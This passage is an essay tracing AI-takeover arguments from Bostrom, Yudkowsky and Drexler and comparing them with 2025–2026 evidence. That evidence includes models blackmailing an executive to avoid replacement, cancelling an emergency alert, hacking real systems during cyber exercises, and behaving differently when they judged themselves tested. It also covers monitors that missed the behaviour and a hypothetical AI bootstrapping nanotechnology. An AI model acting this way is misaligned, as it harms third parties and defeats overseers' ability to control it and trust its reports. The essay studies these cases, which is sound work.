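An AI with a limited goal has much less reason to attack people. If it wants only 20 trillion digits and has a 99.9 percent chance of getting them with the electricity it buys, it would attack only if a takeover was more likely than that to succeed. But this protects people only while the AI is unsure of winning. Bostrom noted that a machine asked to make 32 paperclips might still acquire resources without limit, to keep checking that it had counted correctly. Even a tiny penalty for each check would eventually stop the checking.

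Designers could also penalize the AI for harming people. If it lost utility equal to 2,000 trillion digits whenever it took something people needed, a takeover would never leave it better off. But designers would have to define what people need and make the penalty large enough. A penalty of 900 trillion digits would still leave a gain of 100 trillion from a takeover certain to succeed.

### Nanotechnology becomes a tool

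Nanotechnology took on a new role as a possible means for the pi machine to carry out its plan. In a 2007 Self-Aware Systems talk, Omohundro asked an audience to imagine 2030 with both self-improving AI and productive nanotechnology, much as Drexler had considered the two together. Yudkowsky instead described how an AI might invent nanotechnology for its own purposes, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

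Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than people and finds human hands too slow. It works out how proteins fold, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and send them back in vials. Somebody it has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the contents. The proteins assemble into a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and this machine builds better ones. This might take a week, which would be about 19,000 years of thinking time for the AI.

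This is nearly the path from proteins to molecular machines that Drexler proposed in 1981, with an AI in place of the engineers. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only imagined it. The one-week timeline is doubtful, because some of the laboratories he had in mind took 72 hours to fill an order. A week would allow only two batches, so the AI would have to get the design of a new kind of machine almost right before building anything.

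Once it had fast machinery, such an AI would not need armies or blackmail. It would not have to hate people either, Yudkowsky wrote, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, argued similarly that AIs might find better uses for energy than supporting human life. Some sympathetic readers thought nanotechnology weakened the case. A commenter in the forum discussion *For FAI* said that a chain of reasoning from smart computers to nanobots would have made the whole movement look like "soft science fiction". But the argument depends only on the AI having some fast way to act on the world. Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable".

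In 2008 Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because he thought cheap molecular computers would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. He joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. But he now insisted that the AI be Friendly.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these arguments. The first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could resist it. It could behave well while it was weak and turn on people later, perhaps after secretly preparing molecular factories. Bostrom thought that restrictions, such as isolating it or adding tripwires that shut it down, would work only for a time, and that the lasting solution was to choose its motivation, possibly by asking it to work out what people would want if they thought longer and better. This resembles I. J. Good's plan to ask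 the machine about ethics, except that the designers would have to make it care about the answer before switching it on.

| | Where the goals come from | How people come to harm | Role of nanotechnology | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, 1984 | People who don't know what they want, and a careless slip in a self-improving program | The program puts its own goals first | None | Take responsibility for how wishes are carried out |
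| Drexler, 1986 | Left open | More capable machines displace people, or states use machines to discard them | A separate danger that AI makes worse | AI systems that check one another, active shields, and democracies in the lead |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human culture, which machines inherit and develop | Machines do everything better and more cheaply | Could help build smaller, faster computers | None for displacement itself; people can move their minds into machines |
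| Bostrom, 2014 | Almost any final goal that leaves out what people value | The machine takes resources and removes threats | A tool the machine might use | Solve the problem of control before building a superintelligence |

### How sudden would it be?

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one machine could get so far ahead. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) later collected the exchange. Hanson asked readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps them to itself, and plans to emerge one day and take over most of the world's industries. He argued that investors would want very strong evidence before believing this, because the improvements tools make to one another usually run out, and companies do better by trading with everybody else than by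 working alone.

Yudkowsky thought minds were different from tools. Humans have brains only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and they went from caves to skyscrapers without a sudden jump in brain size. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,670 in all and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process never stops, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,160 rounds. A tiny change in the machine could therefore alter the outcome enormously. But this assumes that the figure stays the same as the easy improvements get used up, which Hanson doubted. A doubling would also take centuries if each round took months.

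Yudkowsky also gave a reply that does not require a sudden jump. One AI might solve protein folding three days before its rival, develop nanotechnology six hours before it, and then disable the rival's work. Drexler had said in 1986 that a lag of a single day could be fatal. This argument depends heavily on nanotechnology, or something equally fast, because a six-hour lead means little if factories take years to build.

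If Hanson is right, many AI systems would develop together and no single one could defeat the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that in that case a majority of Friendly AIs might be enough to protect people, which is roughly what Drexler had hoped for. The systems would still need suitable goals, but people would not have to get everything right the first time.

### Possible machines and likely ones

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, raised a different objection in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought the classic arguments moved too quickly from what is possible to what is likely. Most possible arrangements of an airplane's parts would not fly, but passengers do not worry, because engineers do not choose arrangements at random. Garfinkel also argued that engineers improve a machine's abilities and its goals together. A household robot that cleans well but throws out its owner's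 letters is not yet useful, so nobody would buy it.

Bostrom would reply to the first point that orthogonality shows only that intelligence alone won't make a machine safe, and was never a prediction. He also thought it would probably be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than human values. That was a reasonable guess about engineering in 2012, but neither thesis supports it.

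The worked example of the pi machine answers the second point better. While its chance of success is 1 percent, the machine buys electricity as an honest customer would, so its owners learn nothing about its goal by watching it. A more capable machine is better able to tell when to wait.

But Garfinkel expected machines to improve gradually, and early ones would probably misjudge their chances of success. A machine that put its chance at 3 percent when it was really 0.1 percent would attack and almost certainly fail, and its makers would discover its goals. People would get no warning only if the first machines with dangerous goals judged their own strength accurately without any practice.

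## 2015 to 2026: the old expectations compared with trained AI systems

Ben Garfinkel expected people to learn about machines' goals from early, clumsy failures. Drexler thought in 2018 that people could already learn a good deal from machines that worked. In a talk that year, he said that the first people to think about advanced AI had no idea what it would look like, so they started from the only intelligent actors they knew, themselves, and arrived at the idea of a rational agent pursuing a goal. He thought real systems now provided a better starting point. They were products of research and development that did particular jobs, such as recognizing faces or translating text.

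### Superintelligence without an agent

In 2019 Drexler published a long report with the same title as the talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system completes in limited time with limited resources. Services could expand to cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services, at a superhuman level. People would then have superintelligence, but no single system would need to do everything or have a goal for the world as a whole.

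Drexler's main example is translation. A program translates chemistry textbooks better if it understands chemistry, and novels better if it understands people, so the ideal translator might know more than any human being. But it would still only take in one text and put out another. If its makers scored it on translation quality minus computing cost, taking over a second data center to translate a recipe would lower its score. Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his own argument. If the thesis is right, even a superintelligence can have a small, short-term goal, and such a goal gives it little reason to gather resources or protect itself.

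Drexler thought an intelligence explosion could happen without the self-redesigning machine that I. J. Good had imagined. AI research is a collection of technical tasks, such as designing networks and choosing training settings, and engineers can automate these one at a time. The technology would then improve faster and faster. Drexler thought self-transforming agents would be harder to build than AI services and would add nothing that people needed.

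Much of this was already in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, including the engineering program without a personality and the idea of many systems checking one another. He also built that idea into the Agora, his proposed market of programs. But one chapter of the 2019 report says that AI services bring "ample risks", because they could strengthen bad actors, produce addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build. Asked in 2018 about the greatest threats of the next ten or twenty years, Drexler named instability, and one of his examples was somebody releasing a competent hacking system trained by reinforcement learning.

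In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from his newsletter AI Prospects, he compares the arrangement to the way institutions run large projects. Several AI systems propose rival plans and criticize one another's, people choose among the plans, specialized systems carry out limited pieces of the work, and others monitor the results. He argues that this structure would make the whole trustworthy without requiring any single component to be reliable. He used a suspension bridge to make the same argument in 1986, and it still depends on the components not all failing for the same reason.

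### The spread of agents

One objection to Drexler's view is that people want agents. Someone planning a holiday does not want to use one service to search for flights and another to compare hotels. Drexler himself called agents useful products and counted self-driving cars among them. In his newsletter, he argues that the spread of "agentic" systems fits his view, because they mostly organize work on an assigned task and do not pursue an agenda of their own.

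He is right that today's agents usually start when somebody gives them a task. But a limited task does not by itself limit the means. An agent asked to find one file can still break into many computers looking for it. To keep the service bounded, somebody has to decide where the agent may look, and something has to enforce that decision. This work is tedious, and people buy agents largely to avoid tedious work. Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning about giving a servant too much freedom to choose its methods applies even when the servant's goal is small.

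### What training adds

In the texts of the 1980s, a machine might get its goals from a careless programmer, from competition with other machines, or from modifying itself. Today's language models get their dispositions from training. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each error, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Later, the developers reward the model for answers and actions that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, and further adjustments make similar behavior more likely. Developers don't write the resulting tendencies into the model directly and can't simply read them off the numbers.

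EURISKO and Hans Moravec's kitchen robot, with its pain and pleasure signals, came closest to this, but neither learned from human writing. John McCarthy had expected humanlike motives to take a lot of work to build, but people could produce something similar by accident when they trained models to predict human writing. To predict what a frightened or ambitious character will do next, a model has to learn how frightened and ambitious people behave.

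Drexler discussed this as the "mimicry channel" in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He still denied that AI systems have a basic drive to survive. Every animal descends from ancestors that lived long enough to breed, whereas training keeps the settings that do the task better and does not score a model's own continued existence. Developers select models for being useful and pleasing to people, so he compared the models to domestic animals, as he had compared dogs with states in 1986. He warned that this selection would make systems extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, which would weaken people's judgment and independence.

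Minsky's chess machine is a problem for this argument, because nobody scored it on owning computers either. Drexler answered that such reasoning applies only to systems that act on final goals, and that a system can reason about goals without acting on them. But reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for reaching a result despite obstacles. A model that has learned to do this well has something very like a final goal while the task lasts. Drexler acknowledged this possibility and called the risk "contingent", meaning it comes from particular design choices and not from intelligence itself. People could therefore avoid it if they were willing to give up the products those choices make possible.

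The selection could also change. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, expects the internet to become an ecology of people, agents and data-collecting programs, some of them preying on others. If agents come to pay for their own computing, the ones that keep themselves running will spread, whether or not people find them pleasant. They would then be more like Drexler's states than his dogs. Drexler warns ("beware!") about such economic pressures in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

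### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. Each model could read and send email and had a harmless business goal. The researchers then gave the model a reason to act against its employer by letting it learn that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's aims now conflicted with its assigned goal. In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair.

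Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and most of the models canceled the emergency alert in at least some runs. Nobody had instructed the models to preserve themselves or hurt anyone.

This is fairly direct evidence against the view that a machine will resist replacement only if somebody deliberately builds in a will to live. But the researchers designed the scenarios to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, and they described the setup as contrived. An email about an affair next to an email about a shutdown also reads like the beginning of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers can predict what comes next. It is therefore hard to tell from the study whether a model worked out that blackmail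 would serve its goal or continued a familiar story. The difference hardly matters to the executive, but it matters for predicting what a model will do, because a model pursuing a goal would keep making new plans after the story had ended.

In a simulated office, the models treated one man's life as an obstacle. This showed indifference, like a reservoir engineer's toward burrowing animals, rather than a goal of killing people. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55 percent of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and about 7 percent of the time when it wrote that it was in a test.

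### Four intrusions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, where a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

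To look for further cases, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Garfinkel was right that early failures would give people a warning, but one of the four incidents dated from January and went unnoticed until August.

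The most serious case involved the model Claude Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, it kept concluding that the internet it had reached was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real. In July, Anthropic took this reasoning more or less at face value and explained the incidents as a mistake about what was real. It later tested that explanation by restarting the model partway through the exercise with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

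Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model at first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realized it was not and stopped at once. In most reruns, however, it carried on.

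Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning that excused it. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. The finding about concealment also covers only what the models did during the incidents. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answers.

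These incidents resemble Vernor Vinge's *True Names* more than they do most of the later theory. Like the Mailman, Mythos 5 was doing a job somebody had given it. It had no known plan beyond finding the hidden data, let alone one that required people to die out.

The assessment also tests Drexler's idea that systems can check one another. Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor on the records, and those that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody was coming to harm. A second monitor of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake. This supports Drexler's advice to use checkers of different designs, and it is evidence against expecting checkers to fail independently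 just because they are separate programs.

### The British investigation

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had an incident while running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for the other models together. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that they had not told the models to stay off it. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code past the maintainer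 of a real software project. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was imaginary. They added facts to the running summary of the model's work from just before the attack, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

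With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With sixteen, it still attacked in every observed run. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

Information about harm barely changed what Mythos 5 did, while a prohibition changed it a lot. That is worrying because regard for people is supposed to prevent harm in cases that designers didn't foresee and so couldn't prohibit. But a machine whose final goals were opposed to ours would have no reason to respect the prohibition either, unless it was biding its time, and then it would be unlikely to attack strangers in front of its testers. Mythos 5's behavior looked more like a narrow focus on finishing its task.

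Mythos 5's excuses are further evidence of this. The maintainer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from the file that the maintainer was himself an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the model had only been careless, some of its errors would have favored the opposite conclusion.

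Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, but six of the seven in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The newest Claude model tested, Opus 5.5, did much better, but the investigators suspect that this is partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test. They excluded another company's model, GPT-6 Astra, because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its results.

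Anthropic's own replication had the same problem. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 had behaved much better when it wrote that it was in a test. A model's remarks about whether a situation is real therefore reveal little about how it will behave in a real one, and better simulations may not help for long if models get better at recognizing them.

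### Two views of where this leads

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes all four claims about superintelligence without much hedging. They argue that training selects a model for scoring well, but what the model ends up pursuing may match the score only during training. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong preferences would satisfy them in ways nobody foresaw, and humans would be unlikely to be part of the result. They want an international ban on building such systems.

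The Computational Complexity blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires an AI to keep steering toward an outcome when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings, and the agents that worked for 34 hours on one exercise did that.

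In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense.

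The two sides disagree less about current machines than about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. Kapoor and his co-authors can point out that ordinary precautions would have worked in 2026. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that such precautions work on a machine that gets out through a gap left by mistake, but that a superintelligence would look for ways through the barriers meant to contain it. Vinge made the same point with his example of the prisoner.

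Taking over a country involves many open-ended tasks, such as winning allies and keeping factories supplied, which on this view AI does comparatively badly. But breaking into a computer has a checkable result, so training can make a model very good at it. A society could therefore suffer serious cyberattacks on its hospitals and power grids even if it stayed safe from conquest by machines for a long time.

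So far the evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's account of how unwanted tendencies arise better than it supports their prediction of human extinction. Anthropic did not intend Mythos 5's recklessness, did not predict it from tests before release, and could not find a single root cause afterwards. But its investigators found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the models had not trained on. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training can't correct such faults, though it doesn't show whether the correction would hold in a machine much cleverer than its trainers.

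### Proteins without assemblers

In 1981, Drexler proposed designing new proteins as the first step toward assemblers. This was very hard for decades, until machine learning made it much easier. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler wrote in 2024 that the old obstacle had "melted away", but that a long chain of developments remained, from systems of proteins through several further generations of materials and devices.

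In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with specialized biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests produced evidence of binding to all five targets. The news site UA.News reported that about 11 percent of the designs bound.

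This makes one part of Yudkowsky's 2008 story more plausible, the part in which an AI designs proteins and has laboratories make them. But the story left out the repeated testing that an 11 percent success rate would require. If each design has an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tries 26 of them has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one that binds. But if a crude molecular machine needs ten new parts that all have to work the first time, the chance of success is about one in four billion. An AI could test and improve the parts separately, as human engineers do, but that would require many rounds of experiments, which take time however fast the AI thinks. Robots may shorten these experiments. Ventura notes that some laboratories already have software and robots that plan and carry out materials experiments.

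Binding, in which a protein sticks to a target, is also only a first step toward Drexler's machines, which would have to hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right place, let it form a bond, and then do it again.

His opinion of the two technologies has changed since he set them side by side in 1986. He now writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because ordinary robots and automated research would already change what people can do in much the same way. His current argument therefore depends little on whether gray goo is possible. Skeptics about superintelligence also gain little by showing that assemblers are far off, since the agents of 2026 did their damage with only an internet connection.

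### A proof without a takeover

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, without the takeover in the example credited to Minsky.

This counts against the view that a machine able to settle the hypothesis would necessarily seize resources. It supports Drexler's argument that AI can produce superhuman results on a task that people have set and limited, and it would also have pleased McCarthy.

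The proof does not test the example itself, which has the same conditions as the chess version. Nobody has shown that the AI behind the proof met all of those conditions, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. The proof also required no more computing than people were willing to provide. An AI that can finish its work with what it has been given has little reason to take more, so its success is almost no evidence of what it would do if it got stuck.

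The cybersecurity exercises come closer to the conditions of Minsky's example. The agents had a connection to the outside world and a harmless assigned goal, which was to find a hidden piece of data that would be worthless once the exercise ended. Anthropic admits that it had never before tested an exercise with no intended solution inside its limits. When the agents got stuck, they looked for what they needed on other people's computers. What they took was tiny compared with the Earth's resources, and a clear enough instruction or fact could still stop most of the agents.
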